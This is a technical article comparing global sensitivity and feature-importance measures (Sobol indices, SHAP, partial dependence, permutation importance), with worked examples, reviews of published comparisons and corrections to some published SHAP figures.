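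Their main theorem is that every function with finite variance is a unique and stable sum of these building blocks, and that the blocks for a given set of inputs add up to the component for that set. Finding the components therefore means estimating coefficients. When the inputs are independent, the result is the ordinary decomposition.

A decomposition of f over only the inputs f uses already meets the condition. Because the generalised decomposition is unique, it must be this one, and every component involving an unused input is zero. For f = x1, the only component is f_1 = x1. The generalised decomposition therefore assigns x2 zero importance, as the marginal measures do, even though its definition uses only the real input distribution.

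The component variances still do not sum to the prediction variance, because main effects can be correlated. One way to divide the prediction variance is to assign each component its covariance with the prediction. For f = x1 + 2·x2 with standard normal inputs and a correlation of −0.8, the shares of the variance are −0.33 for x1 and 1.33 for x2. Owen and Prieur object to negative importance because it ranks an input that the model uses below one that it does not use. Their preferred measure, the Shapley effect, is never negative, but it can be positive for inputs that the model does not use.

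In their experiments, Ferrere and colleagues found that low-order components usually dominate. They used a simple method that estimates the densities from data, and it reproduced at least 85% of the variance of each model's predictions. They present the method as a proof of concept and give no theory of its errors, so nobody yet knows how quickly the estimates improve with more data or how much errors in the densities matter. The assumption on the density also excludes designs with forbidden combinations of inputs, such as a beam whose width may never exceed its height.

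### What is hard to estimate

Marginal measures can be computed from the data and the model alone, but conditional SHAP also requires the average prediction given each coalition of inputs. With ten inputs, that means 1,022 conditional averages, excluding the empty and full coalitions. *A comparative study of methods for estimating model-agnostic Shapley value explanations* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2024) compares two families of estimators for these averages. One samples the absent inputs from an estimated conditional distribution and averages the predictions. The other trains regression models to predict f from the present inputs alone, which works because the conditional average is the best prediction under squared error.

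Methods that assume a family of distributions, such as the normal, were the most accurate when the assumption was nearly right. When the distribution was unknown, as in most real datasets, the best choices were generative models, which learn to produce realistic rows, and regressions of the same form as the model under study. Regression methods often take longer to train than sampling methods but then explain predictions faster. For a linear model with normal inputs, Chen and colleagues derived formulas that require one slow computation, after which each row can be explained quickly.

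Strong correlation also makes the uncertainty of importance estimates hard to measure. Gnasso constructs confidence intervals for a global importance equal to the Shapley effect multiplied by the prediction variance. With 500 rows, a correlation of 0.8 between x1 and x2, and the model f = 2·x1 + x3, the true values are 2.72 for x1 and 1.28 for the unused x2. The average estimates were close, at 2.77 and 1.25, but the 95% intervals contained the true value in only 77% and 70% of the simulations. In a similar test at a correlation of 0.9, coverage was 73% and 68%, and larger samples did not raise it to 95%. For correlations of about 0.9 or more, Gnasso recommends either a bootstrap, which estimates the uncertainty by resampling the data, or a single importance for the whole group of correlated inputs.

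## What published comparisons found

Few published studies compute Sobol indices, SHAP importance and partial-dependence importance for the same model. In December 2025, Palar and colleagues did so for two formulas and two engineering surrogate models, and added their own score, which averages the spread of the individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. They treated all inputs as independent, so any disagreement between the measures must come from interactions, differently shaped main effects or calculation errors.

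### A formula with one strong interaction

The first formula is

y = 0.2·x1 − 5·x2 + 10·x2·(1 if x3 > 0, otherwise 0)

with each input uniform between −1 and 1. The terms in x2 add up to 5·x2 when x3 is positive and to −5·x2 otherwise. The formula is therefore 0.2·x1 + 5·x2·s, where s is the sign of x3, and it has the same structure as the running example. The main effect of x1 has variance 0.04/3 = 0.013, and the interaction of x2 and x3 has variance 25/3 = 8.33, which is 99.8% of the total.

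Each cell below gives the value that Palar and colleagues published, followed by the exact value.

| Measure | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order Sobol index | 0.001, 0.002 | 0.004, 0 | 0.001, 0 |
| Total Sobol index | 0.003, 0.002 | 0.997, 0.998 | 0.998, 0.998 |
| Partial-dependence importance | 0.116, 0.115 | 0.003, 0 | 0.010, 0 |
| ICE-based importance | 0.116, 0.115 | 2.908, 2.887 | 2.505, 2.5 |
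| SHAP importance | 0.552, 0.10 | 1.750, 1.25 | 0.750, 1.25 |

Partial-dependence importance ranks x1 first, although x1 accounts for only 0.2% of the prediction variance. The exact first-order Sobol index also ranks x1 first, but the published estimates of that index rank x2 first because their sampling error is larger than the true index of x1.

x2 and x3 have the same total index, but the ICE-based score ranks x2 higher. Every curve of x2 is a straight line with slope 5 or −5, so they all have the same spread. Each curve of x3 is a step with a height of 10 times the absolute value of x2, so some steps are tiny and others large. The total index gives extra weight to the large steps, which makes up for the tiny ones.

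The published SHAP importances are wrong. Since x1 interacts with no other input, its SHAP value is 0.2·x1, which has a mean absolute value of 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.10. The published mean of 0.552 is impossible because the absolute value never exceeds 0.2. The inputs x2 and x3 each have a SHAP value of 2.5·x2·s, half of their interaction, with a mean absolute value of 2.5 × 1/2 = 1.25.

Another table in the same paper supports the exact figures, with a mean absolute SHAP interaction value of 1.246 for x2 and x3 and zero for the other pairs. Neither x2 nor x3 has a main effect, so this interaction value is the whole SHAP value of each, and their importances must be equal. The choice between marginal and conditional SHAP cannot explain the discrepancy either, because the two versions are the same for independent inputs.

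The paper's main conclusion still holds, since the exact SHAP importances of x2 and x3 are also far higher than that of x1. However, going by the published figures, x2 would seem to matter more than twice as much as x3, although their exact SHAP importances are equal.

### The Friedman function

The second formula is a standard test function named after the statistician Jerome Friedman:

f = 10·sin(π·x1·x2) + 20·(x3 − 0.5)² + 10·x4 − 5·x5

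Each input is uniform between 0 and 1, and only x1 and x2 interact. Palar and colleagues published the values in every row except the last.

| Measure | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | x5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order Sobol index | 0.195 | 0.198 | 0.091 | 0.348 | 0.086 |
| Total Sobol index | 0.272 | 0.271 | 0.091 | 0.348 | 0.086 |
| Partial-dependence importance | 2.176 | 2.175 | 1.509 | 2.908 | 1.454 |
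| ICE-based importance | 2.415 | 2.422 | 1.509 | 2.908 | 1.454 |
| SHAP importance, published | 2.278 | 2.278 | 1.707 | 2.503 | 1.256 |
| SHAP importance, exact | 1.90 | 1.90 | 1.28 | 2.50 | 1.25 |

Every measure ranks x4 first, x1 and x2 tied for second (apart from small sampling differences), x3 fourth and x5 last. The interaction is too weak to change the order, with a variance of about 1.8, compared with 4.7 for the main effect of x1 and 8.3 for that of x4.

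The published SHAP importances of x4 and x5 are correct, but those of x1, x2 and x3 are too high. The SHAP value of x3 is its main effect, 20·(x3 − 0.5)² − 5/3, which is negative when x3 is within 0.289 of 0.5 and positive further out. The mean absolute value of this effect is 1.283, so the published importance of x3 is a third too high.

A likely cause is the use of a single central point in place of the background sample. This shortcut gives importances of 2.24 for x1 and x2, 1.67 for x3, 2.50 for x4 and 1.25 for x5, all within 3% of the published figures. It does not explain the errors for the three-input formula, because the central point gives the exact importances there.

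The corrected values leave the order unchanged, but the exact SHAP importance of x3 is only 3% above that of x5, compared with 36% in the published values. A small sampling error could reverse a 3% gap.

### Two engineering surrogates

The third case is the side-to-side bending moment at the base of an offshore wind turbine's tower. Palar and colleagues fitted a polynomial chaos surrogate to 2,000 simulations with five inputs. On 500 further simulations, it explained 97% of the variance (R² = 0.97). Wind speed ranks first under every measure, and wave period and wind direction relative to the platform hardly matter.

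Partial-dependence and ICE-based importance put wind direction slightly ahead of wave height, while SHAP importance gives wind direction only about half the importance of wave height. The paper nevertheless states that all the measures rank wind direction second, which contradicts its description of the SHAP result.

This split may not be real. The strongest interaction in the model is between wind direction and wave height, and SHAP divides it equally between them, so it does not obviously favour either. The shape of the wave-height effect may matter more. The bending moment peaks on both sides of the central wave height, much as the effect of x3 in the Friedman function rises on both sides of 0.5. A central reference point inflated the importance of x3 by a third and could have inflated that of wave height too. It would distort the importance of wind direction less, because that effect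 mostly rises. Recomputing the SHAP values against the full input distribution would show whether the split is real.

The fourth case is the drag of aircraft wing sections, or airfoils. The data cover 510 airfoils at 13 angles of attack, with 6,600 simulations left after cleaning. The nine inputs are the angle of attack and eight numbers that describe the airfoil's shape, four for each surface. The surrogate was trained on 6,000 of the simulations and had an R² of 0.994 on the other 600.

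All the measures rank the angle of attack first, followed by the same three upper-surface parameters. They differ on the order of the less influential inputs, and Palar and colleagues call these differences negligible. That is fair for an engineer choosing what to improve first, but one deciding which inputs to leave out of a study would need the lower ranks. Averaging hides the most about the lower-ranked inputs. For example, raising one lower-surface parameter increases drag at positive angles of attack and decreases it at lower ones, so its partial-dependence curve is nearly flat.

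Each airfoil appears at up to 13 angles, so if the test rows were a random sample, most of their shapes were also in the training data. The high R² would then mainly measure how well the surrogate fills in missing angles, rather than how well it predicts the drag of new shapes. The independence assumption is also questionable, because the shape numbers come from real airfoils and are probably correlated. Drawing them independently produces shapes unlike any in the database.

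### Sobol and SHAP on river models

Yeste, Melsen and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning metamodelling for global sensitivity analysis*, compared total Sobol indices with SHAP importance on three models that simulate river flow from weather data, repeating the study for three rivers in northern Germany. The inputs are the models' adjustable parameters, which number 5, 9 and 13. The output is the Kling–Gupta efficiency, which scores how closely the simulated daily flow matches the measured flow, with 1 for a perfect match.

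The study computed the total indices from the river models themselves, using 10,000 rows, which required 70,000 to 150,000 runs per model and river. It then trained a random forest, a neural network and a linear model on 10,000 of those runs and computed importance scores from these surrogates. This design also tests whether a surrogate preserves the original model's ranking of the inputs, which a comparison on a single fitted model does not.

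Permutation importance is proportional to the total Sobol index T_i when the inputs are independent and the surrogate reproduces the model exactly. In that case, shuffling the column of input i raises the mean squared error by 2·T_i·Var(f). This is Jansen's formula, since a shuffled column acts as an independent draw of X_i. An analyst who already has permutation importances measured by squared error can therefore divide them by twice the prediction variance to get total indices.

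With the forest and the neural network, permutation importance reproduced both the ranking and the relative sizes of the total Sobol indices. SHAP importance gave nearly the same ranking, with more scatter around the trend. SHAP importance rose with the total index in all three models. This relationship should be curved, because the total index squares the effects and SHAP importance does not.

The linear surrogate reproduced only 26% of the variance of the 13-parameter model, and its permutation importances clearly differed from the total Sobol indices. It reproduced 74% of the variance of the five-parameter model, and its importances there were satisfactory.

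The agreement between SHAP and Sobol is more convincing because the output has a long lower tail, with some parameter settings of the 13-parameter model scoring as low as about −5. Sobol indices are based on variance, so they give such settings far more weight than SHAP importance, which uses mean absolute values, yet the two methods ranked the leading parameters in nearly the same order. Because of this tail, both rankings may mostly identify the parameters that make the simulation very bad, and a modeller who wants to improve a good simulation may need a different ranking. Yeste and colleagues suggest plotting each SHAP value against the score for this reason.

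### Main effects and SHAP on real datasets

Ferrere and colleagues trained boosted trees and a neural network on each of five datasets, at least two of which are classification problems. For each input, they compared the mean absolute SHAP value with the mean absolute value of its main effect under the generalised functional ANOVA decomposition. Because both measures are mean absolute values, differences between them come from interactions, correlations between inputs and estimation error, rather than from comparing a standard deviation with a mean absolute value.

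Agreement was measured by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation over the five datasets was 0.913 for TreeSHAP on the boosted trees, 0.934 for KernelSHAP on the networks and 0.930 for DeepSHAP, a faster approximation for networks.

The lowest value, 0.762, came from a dataset of hourly bicycle rentals. The table shows five of its eight inputs, with scores as percentages of the total. The paper numbers the inputs, and the names here are correct only if the numbers follow the order of the paper's list.

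| Input | Main effect, trees | TreeSHAP | Main effect, network | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour of the day | 50.4 | 45.5 | 50.6 | 47.4 |
| Day of the week | 1.5 | 9.9 | 2.1 | 10.2 |
| Season | 10.8 | 9.3 | 7.9 | 7.6 |
| Apparent temperature | 20.3 | 20.3 | 22.7 | 20.5 |
| Humidity | 10.4 | 8.9 | 12.0 | 7.9 |

For the boosted trees, day of the week ranks seventh by main effect and third by SHAP, while the other seven inputs keep the same relative order. This one change lowers the Spearman correlation between the two rankings from 1 to 0.762. Day of the week probably matters because it affects the hours when people ride. Commuters ride in the morning and evening on working days, while weekend riders tend to go out around midday, so the daily totals can be similar.

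A rank correlation cannot distinguish such a change from a harmless one. On a dataset on electricity grid stability, the rank correlation between main effects and KernelSHAP was 0.888, close to the network's 0.857 for bicycle rentals. Yet both measures sort the twelve grid inputs into the same three groups of four, with shares of about 12–14%, 11–12% and at most about 1%. The inputs change places only within a group, where their scores are nearly equal.

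On a dataset of Californian house prices, KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP rank the eight inputs of one network identically, and both rankings have a rank correlation of 0.976 with the main effects. But KernelSHAP gives the first input, median income, 19.5% of the total importance, while DeepSHAP gives it 11.3%. Both algorithms estimate SHAP values for the same network, so the difference comes from their estimation methods. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* recommends reporting implementation choices alongside SHAP results because these choices can change the numbers and their interpretation.

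### Where the rankings split

In these comparisons, an input with a dominant main effect ranks first under every measure. The rankings differ most clearly for inputs that act mainly through an interaction, such as x2 and x3 in the three-input formula and, apparently, the day of the week in the bicycle data. The other differences are between inputs with nearly equal scores. These results match the theory, but the studies don't show how often serious differences occur in practice. Palar and colleagues took their first formula from Goldstein and colleagues' paper on ICE curves, where it illustrated opposite effects cancelling.

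Measures in one family can agree with each other but disagree with those in another. Francom and Nachtsheim applied several measures to their ten-input model of material strength. The main effects of inputs 6, 3 and 7 explain about 70%, 10% and 5% of the variance. Interactions with input 6 add another 6% for input 3 and 3% for input 7, so first-order indices, total indices and Shapley effects all give the order 6, 3, 7.

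The delta index, which compares whole output distributions, also ranks input 6 first, but it ranks input 7 above input 3, and the scores of these three inputs are much closer together. Taking the logarithm of the output would leave the delta indices unchanged but could change the Sobol indices substantially. Francom and Nachtsheim plotted SHAP values for this model but did not compute SHAP importance.

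### What happens when the analysis is repeated

Palar and colleagues fitted one surrogate to each engineering problem, required an R² above 0.95 and left the surrogate's uncertainty for later work. Without repeated fits, a reader cannot tell which differences in the rankings would hold with new training data. The R² gives only a rough guide. The turbine surrogate leaves 3% of the variance unexplained, so the order of any two inputs whose total indices differ by less than that is doubtful.

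Yeste and colleagues trained five versions of the forest and of the neural network, with different sizes and random seeds, and the SHAP importances largely overlapped. All of these surrogates had an R² above 0.98 on their own training data. The researchers accepted overfitting because they wanted to emulate the river model within the sampled region. However, permuting a column creates input combinations that were not in the training data, so a close fit to the training data does not guarantee accurate importances. The agreement with total indices from the original model provides a check on their accuracy.

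Francom and Nachtsheim estimated the Sobol indices 20 times at each sample size, which shows how much the estimates vary between runs. Their surrogate model also gives an uncertainty for each index.

The largest comparison with repeated runs, *A Comparison of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Explainable AI* (van Stein, Raponi and colleagues, 2022), tested ten methods on 24 benchmark functions with 2 to 64 inputs and 128 to 32,768 samples, using ten random seeds. It excluded SHAP because SHAP needs a fitted model and its training data, and it did not test partial-dependence importance. The Morris method, which averages the absolute change in the output when one input moves by a step, gave the most stable scores across sample sizes. Stability is a weak criterion, as van Stein and colleagues acknowledge, because a method that always returned the same numbers would be perfectly stable.

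One published comparison tested accuracy on random linear functions, whose true ranking is known, with up to 8,192 inputs. Sobol indices did well when the sample was large enough. All the inputs of these functions range from 0 to 1, so exact Sobol indices, SHAP importance and partial-dependence importance would rank them identically. The test can therefore show how well a method estimates its own measure, but not whether the measures can disagree.

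Agreement between two measures also does not validate the model, because both will reflect any false effect the model has learned. *Physics-based prediction, uncertainty quantification and decision-making for IN718 crystallographic texture intensity* (2026) applied Sobol indices and TreeSHAP to a model of 3D-printed metal with four process settings as inputs. It drew the settings independently over their observed ranges and computed the SHAP values on a second surrogate, without testing that surrogate on separate data. The study describes agreement between the two measures as consistency under a shared input distribution, "not independent validation".

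## Which question each measure answers

When two measures rank one model's inputs differently, the right ranking depends on what the analyst wants to do with it. Sensitivity analysts distinguish four purposes, which they call settings. Iooss and Prieur list them:

- Factor prioritisation: find the input whose uncertainty is most worth reducing, because this would reduce the uncertainty of the output most.
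- Factor fixing: find inputs that one can set to a constant without losing information about the output.
- Variance cutting: find which inputs to fix in order to bring the output variance down to a target.
- Factor mapping: find the inputs most responsible for outputs in a particular region, such as overloads.

First-order Sobol indices suit prioritisation, total indices suit fixing, and variance cutting needs indices for groups of inputs. None of the three measures suits mapping, for which an analyst can compare the input values that lead to the region with those that do not. Partial dependence and SHAP importance serve two other purposes. The running example, f = 0.6·x1 + x2·x3 with inputs of +1 or −1, has a different answer to each question:

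| Question | Quantity | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much variance would learning this input alone remove? | S_i · Var(f) | 0.36 | 0 |
| What is the smallest error of a model without this input? | T_i · Var(f) | 0.36 | 1 |
| How much does the average prediction vary with this input? | Partial-dependence importance | 0.6 | 0 |
| How large is this input's credit in a typical prediction? | SHAP importance | 0.6 | 0.5 |

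### Choosing which input to measure better

The first-order index is the expected fraction of the prediction variance that disappears when one learns an input's value, which is the quantity needed for prioritisation. Learning x1 lowers the variance from 1.36 to 1, while learning x2 alone does not lower it. Partial-dependence importance gives the same ranking. The Shapley effect ranks x2 first, at 0.368 against 0.265 for x1, so an analyst relying on it would measure the wrong input. Iooss and Prieur say that the Shapley effect is not precisely suited to this purpose because it mixes an input's main effect with its interactions.

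The first-order index applies to measuring one input at a time. An analyst with money to measure two should choose x2 and x3, which leaves a variance of 0.36, whereas measuring x1 and x2 leaves 1. Picking the best single input and then the best addition to it would miss the pair x2 and x3. For two independent inputs, the expected share of output variance removed by measuring both is S_i + S_j + S_ij, and the same sum applies to variance cutting.

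The first-order Sobol index also assumes that the input can be measured exactly. If an input has a linear effect, an instrument that halves its standard deviation removes only three quarters of the variance it contributes to the output. Measuring an input with an index of 0.4 exactly therefore removes more output variance than halving the standard deviation of an input with an index of 0.5, which removes a fraction of 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375.

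With correlated inputs, S_i is still the expected fraction of output variance removed by learning X_i. If f = x1 and x2 has a correlation of 0.8 with x1, learning x2 removes 64% of the variance, which is useful if x2 is cheap to measure and x1 is not. However, tightening the manufacturing tolerance of x2 may leave x1, and therefore f, as variable as before. Iooss and Prieur assume that one cannot change the variance of one correlated input independently of the others, and conclude that Sobol indices can no longer be used directly for prioritisation or variance cutting.

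### Fixing or dropping an input

Hart and Gremaud (2018) prove in *An approximation theoretic perspective of Sobol' indices with dependent variables* that the total Sobol index T_i is the smallest relative squared error of any approximation of f that omits X_i, whether or not the inputs are independent. The best such approximation is the average of f given the other inputs. Its mean squared error is the average variance that X_i still causes once the others are known, which is the numerator of T_i. If T_i is 0.01, some function of the remaining inputs reproduces 99% of the variance of f, and no surrogate trained without X_i can do better.

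Setting an input to a constant usually gives a mean squared error larger than the numerator of T_i. If the inputs are independent and the constant is drawn at random from the input's own distribution, the expected error is twice that numerator, by the same argument as for Jansen's formula. In the running example, fixing x2 at +1 gives an error of 2, while the numerator of T_2 is 1. The input's mean can also be a poor choice of constant. For f = x², with x evenly spread between −1 and 1, fixing x at its mean of 0 gives an error 2.25 times the prediction variance, while fixing it at 0.577 gives an error equal to the variance.

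For independent inputs, the total index of a group is at most the sum of its members' total indices, so an analyst can drop three inputs with total indices of 0.002 each and lose at most 0.6% of the variance. Hart and Gremaud warn that this bound fails for dependent inputs. If f = x1 + x2, where both inputs are standard normal with a correlation of 0.99, each total index is only 0.005 because each input is nearly a copy of the other, but dropping both loses all of the variance. Analysts with correlated inputs should therefore drop one input at a time and recompute the indices.

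In *MDA for random forests*, Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021) distinguish finding a small set of inputs that predicts well from finding all influential inputs so that experts can study them. If two inputs are strongly correlated, an analyst should keep one for the first task and both for the second. Bénard and colleagues recommend total Sobol indices for the first task and consider Shapley effects well suited to the second.

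*MinShap* (2026) gives an example in which selecting inputs by their Shapley effects can keep one that isn't needed. The input x1 has variance 1, x2 is x1 plus independent noise of variance 1, x3 is x2 plus further independent noise of variance 1, and the outcome is x3 plus noise. The inputs explain a variance of 3, and the Shapley effects before dividing by it are 0.33, 0.83 and 1.83. An analyst who keeps the top two inputs keeps x2 unnecessarily, because x1 and x2 add no information once x3 is known. The numerators of the total Sobol indices are 0, 0 and 1.

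A Shapley effect near zero justifies dropping an input. With d inputs, each one is added last in 1/d of all possible orders, and its contribution there is its total Sobol index T_i, so T_i is at most d times the Shapley effect.

#### What a zero means for independent inputs

If the inputs are independent, a total index of zero means that every component of f involving X_i has zero variance. The model's output then does not depend on X_i, except perhaps on input combinations with zero probability.

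A SHAP importance of zero also means that every component involving X_i has zero variance. SHAP importance is the mean absolute SHAP value, which is zero only if the SHAP value is zero almost everywhere, so the mean squared SHAP value is zero too. That mean square is the sum of V_u/|u|² over all components that involve X_i, where V_u is a component's variance and |u| its number of inputs. No term is negative, so each V_u must be zero.

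A partial-dependence importance of zero establishes only that the main effect is zero. The running example depends on x2, whose partial-dependence importance is zero.

In practice the estimated importance is small instead of zero. The weight 1/|u|² is never below 1/d², so T_i · Var(f) is at most d² times the mean squared SHAP value. If all predictions lie between 0 and 1, no SHAP value is larger than 1 in size, and its square is never larger than its absolute value. This gives

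T_i · Var(f) ≤ d² · (SHAP importance of input i)

With ten inputs, an analyst can drop an input whose SHAP importance is 0.0001 with a guaranteed mean squared error of at most 0.01. At an importance of 0.01, the bound is 1, which is uninformative because the variance of such a model never exceeds 0.25. If the model has no interactions among more than two inputs, 4 replaces d² in the bound, and an importance of 0.0025 is low enough to keep the error within 0.01. An analyst who does not yet have SHAP values would do better to estimate T_i directly.

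#### A ring of data that hides an input

Scientists often drop inputs with low SHAP importance from models of correlated data, where the argument above does not apply. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that this can remove an input that affects the function's output. In their counterexample, the data lie on a ring in the plane of two inputs. The function varies with both inputs along the ring, yet the marginal SHAP value of x1 is zero at every point on it.

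Marginal SHAP evaluates the function at points that combine the x1 of one row with the x2 of another, and many of these points fall in the hole of the ring or in the corners outside it. No data constrain the function there, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues could use a linear program to choose values that cancel the credit x1 receives on the ring.

Four data points are enough to see the cancellation. Suppose the rows (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) are equally common, and

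f = x1·(1 − 4·x2²)

On all four rows, f equals x1. At the unobserved point (1, 1), however, f is −3.

The credit of x1 at (1, 0) is 0, the average of what x1 adds when it joins before x2 and when it joins after. Suppose x1 joins first. The value of x2 is 0 in half of the rows and ±1 in the other half, so the average prediction with x1 = 1 is half of 1 plus half of −3, or −1. The overall average is 0, so x1 adds −1. If x1 joins after x2, the average prediction rises from 0 to 1, so x1 adds 1. The credit of x1 is also 0 on the other three rows.

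The SHAP importance of x1 is therefore 0, and that of x2 is 0.5. If an analyst drops x1 and keeps x2, the best prediction is 0 on every row, although x1 alone gives every prediction exactly. The total Sobol indices under the real distribution are 1 for x1 and 0 for x2.

#### Shuffling the columns first

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a function ignores an input if and only if the input's SHAP values are zero on the whole extended support, which contains every combination of the values that each input takes on its own. In the example, the extended support includes the corners. The SHAP value of x1 at (1, 1) is −2, so the function depends on x1.

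To fix this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues shuffle each column of the data table separately and then compute SHAP values on the shuffled table. The shuffled rows follow the product distribution, in which the inputs are independent, so the SHAP importance again bounds the error of dropping the input. They prove the same bound, d² times the importance, for models with predictions between 0 and 1. They also prove a version for the output of KernelSHAP, with an extra term for the finite sample. That version holds even if KernelSHAP approximates the true SHAP values poorly. In the four-point example, shuffling raises the importance of x1 from 0 to 0.5.

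The guarantee applies to the error averaged over shuffled rows, and the error on real data can be much larger when inputs are strongly correlated. If combinations like the real ones make up only 1% of the shuffled rows, the error on real data can be 100 times the average. Shuffling can also lead an analyst to keep an input that isn't needed to predict the real data, such as x2 in the example, which still has an importance of 0.5.

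Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed their function to produce the failure, so their result shows that it is possible but does not show that it is common in trained models. They say that better methods than SHAP exist for choosing which inputs to drop. For someone who has already computed SHAP values, shuffling takes almost no extra computation, and there is little reason to skip it on correlated data.

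### Setting an input for every case

Partial dependence is the right quantity for an engineer who must choose one setting of x2 before knowing x3. In the running example, her choice makes no difference on average, so an importance of 0 is correct for her decision. If she can choose x2 after seeing x3, she can always make x2·x3 equal to 1, so x2 matters a great deal, as the ICE curves show.

For someone deciding whether to change a setting, the partial-dependence curve is more useful than the importance score. In the earlier example f = 10·B + 2·U, where B is 1 in 1% of cases, the partial-dependence importance of B is about 1, but setting B to 1 in every case would raise the average prediction by 9.9. The score is much smaller because it weights each value of B by how common it is now, while the decision depends on the height of the curve at the new value.

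### Summarising what drove individual predictions

A lender that explains each of 10,000 decisions to applicants with SHAP values may want to know which inputs matter most in those explanations. SHAP importance measures this directly, since it is each input's average absolute SHAP value across the decisions.

SHAP importance is less useful as a final description of an input because it gives neither the direction of the input's effect nor its uncertainty. *φ-Table* (2025) therefore uses it only to choose which inputs go into a table, then fits a simpler statistical summary to the model's predictions to estimate both.

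A SHAP value of zero on one prediction is weaker evidence that an input has no influence than a value of zero on every prediction. In the model 0.5·x2 + x2·x3, where each input is +1 or −1, the SHAP value of x2 at (1, −1) is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, yet changing x2 to −1 raises the prediction from −0.5 to 0.5. *Regional Explanations* (2026) describes such cancellation as a limitation of SHAP values for single predictions, and notes that Shapley effects avoid it because they are built from variances, which never cancel.

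No test can establish that a given set of credits is the true one. Mase and colleagues compare the problem to explaining a lost election. If a candidate lost by 10,000 votes, it seems fair to blame an issue that lost her 11,000, but not if ten issues each lost her more than 10,000. Prediction methods can be compared on accuracy, but attribution methods define credit differently, so comparing them cannot show which is right.

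### Should inputs share an interaction equally?

SHAP values and Shapley effects both divide every interaction equally among its inputs. In the running example, swapping x2 and x3 changes neither the formula nor the input distribution, so there is no reason to give either a larger share. Someone dividing the prediction variance of 1.36 among the three inputs needs shares that add up to that total. Shapley effects do (0.36, 0.5 and 0.5), while total indices count the interaction twice and first-order indices leave it out.

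The symmetry argument is weaker when the inputs differ. In 3·x2 + x3 + x2·x3, one could divide the interaction in proportion to the main effects. That rule also has a fixed total, counts nothing twice and treats interchangeable inputs alike, though it gives no share to an input without a main effect if its partner has one. Additivity rules it out by requiring that an input's credit in the sum of two games equal the sum of its credits in each game. This requirement is natural for predictions, since a boosted-tree model's prediction is the sum of its trees' predictions. It is harder to justify for variances, because the variance of a sum is generally not the sum of the variances.

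Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, question the fixed total itself, since interactions are a reason to expect that importance does not add up. They also object that the Shapley formula averages over all subsets of inputs, most of which would make poor models, and they ask what a Shapley value of 7.2 means. With correlated inputs, they point out, an input that the outcome does not depend on can get a large share. Suppose the outcome is the sum of x2 to x10 plus noise, and all ten inputs are identical copies with variance 1. The inputs explain a variance of 81, and x1 gets a tenth of it, 8.1. (Their general formula for this case, γ²d², would give x1 100, which is more than the inputs explain in total.)

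A more practical objection is that the equal share does not correspond to any decision. Learning x2 alone removes none of the variance, while leaving x2 out of the model increases the unexplained variance by 1. The Shapley effect of 0.5 is the expected reduction in variance from learning x2 when the inputs are learned in random order, and few projects gather information that way. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues more generally that the game behind these explanations does not match their proposed uses. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen showing that a score can satisfy Shapley's axioms and still be unsuitable for choosing a subset of inputs.

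Because SHAP shares interactions equally among the inputs involved, its importances also don't show whether an input has an effect on its own. The running example has the same SHAP importances as the additive model from the section on SHAP, but learning x2 alone reduces the output variance on average only in the additive model.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) objects to SHAP on logical grounds. It counts an input as relevant to a prediction if it belongs to some minimal set of input values that fixes the prediction. Under the AND rule, which predicts 1 only if both inputs are 1, x2 = 0 is enough to fix the prediction at 0. At (1, 0), x1 is therefore irrelevant, yet its SHAP value is 1/8. The paper proves that for some functions an irrelevant input gets a larger SHAP value than a relevant one. This matters more to a user who reads SHAP values as a list of reasons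 sufficient for the decision than to one who reads them as shares of the distance from the average prediction, which is all the definition guarantees.

Defenders reply that the critics are objecting to particular uses of the Shapley value. According to Herren and colleagues, Chen and colleagues argued in 2020 that the general approach is sound, but that users must work out which version of the Shapley value suits their problem. Borgonovo and colleagues similarly see the freedom to choose the value function as an advantage, provided the analyst first decides what insight to look for.

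This reply is fair, but it relies on users to interpret the values correctly, and Herren and colleagues also cite a finding that many professional data scientists misinterpret Shapley values. For independent inputs, reporting S_i and T_i together is better. If no interaction involves more than two inputs, the Shapley effect is the average of S_i and T_i, and the average alone is not enough to recover them.

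Shapley effects, which share variance equally, are most useful when inputs are strongly correlated. In f = x1 + x2 with a correlation of 0.99, each input has a first-order index of 0.995 and a total index of 0.005. The first-order indices sum to 1.99 and the total indices to 0.01, so neither pair divides the variance between the inputs. The Shapley effects are 0.5 and 0.5.

### Accuracy

All three measures describe a model's predictions, so none of them shows whether an input makes those predictions more accurate. Suppose the real outcome is x1 plus noise, and an overfitted model predicts x1 + x2, where the inputs are independent and have the same distribution with variance 1. Every measure rates the two inputs as equally important, but replacing x2 with its mean would lower the model's mean squared error by 1.

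#### Permutation importance and the total index

Permutation importance uses the real outcomes. Its link to the total Sobol index, mentioned earlier for the river models, holds for squared error when the inputs are independent and f is the true regression function, meaning the average real outcome at each setting of the inputs.

1. Write the outcome as Y = f(X) + noise, where the noise averages zero at every X. The model's mean squared error is then the variance of the noise.
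2. Let X′ be X with its i-th value replaced by an independent draw. The error on the shuffled data is the mean square of noise + f(X) − f(X′).
3. The noise averages zero whatever X and X′ are, so the cross term vanishes. The error is the variance of the noise plus the mean square of f(X) − f(X′).
4. The increase in error is therefore the mean square of f(X) − f(X′), which by Jansen's formula is 2·Var(f)·T_i.

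In the running example the permutation importances are 0.72, 2 and 2. Bénard and colleagues prove the corresponding result for random forests as the training sample grows. Permutation importance in scikit-learn converges to 2·Var(f)·T_i, but one option in the R package randomForestSRC converges to Var(f)·T_i, because it averages each row's prediction over many trees with separate shuffles before computing the error.

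If the model is imperfect but the inputs are independent, the squares of f(X) and f(X′) have the same average and cancel. What remains is

permutation importance of input i = 2 · Σ E( m_u · f_u ), summed over every set u that contains i

where m_u and f_u are the components of the true regression function and of the model. Permutation importance thus counts only the part of the model's response that matches reality. For x2 in the overfitted model it is 0, and for an effect with the wrong sign it is negative.

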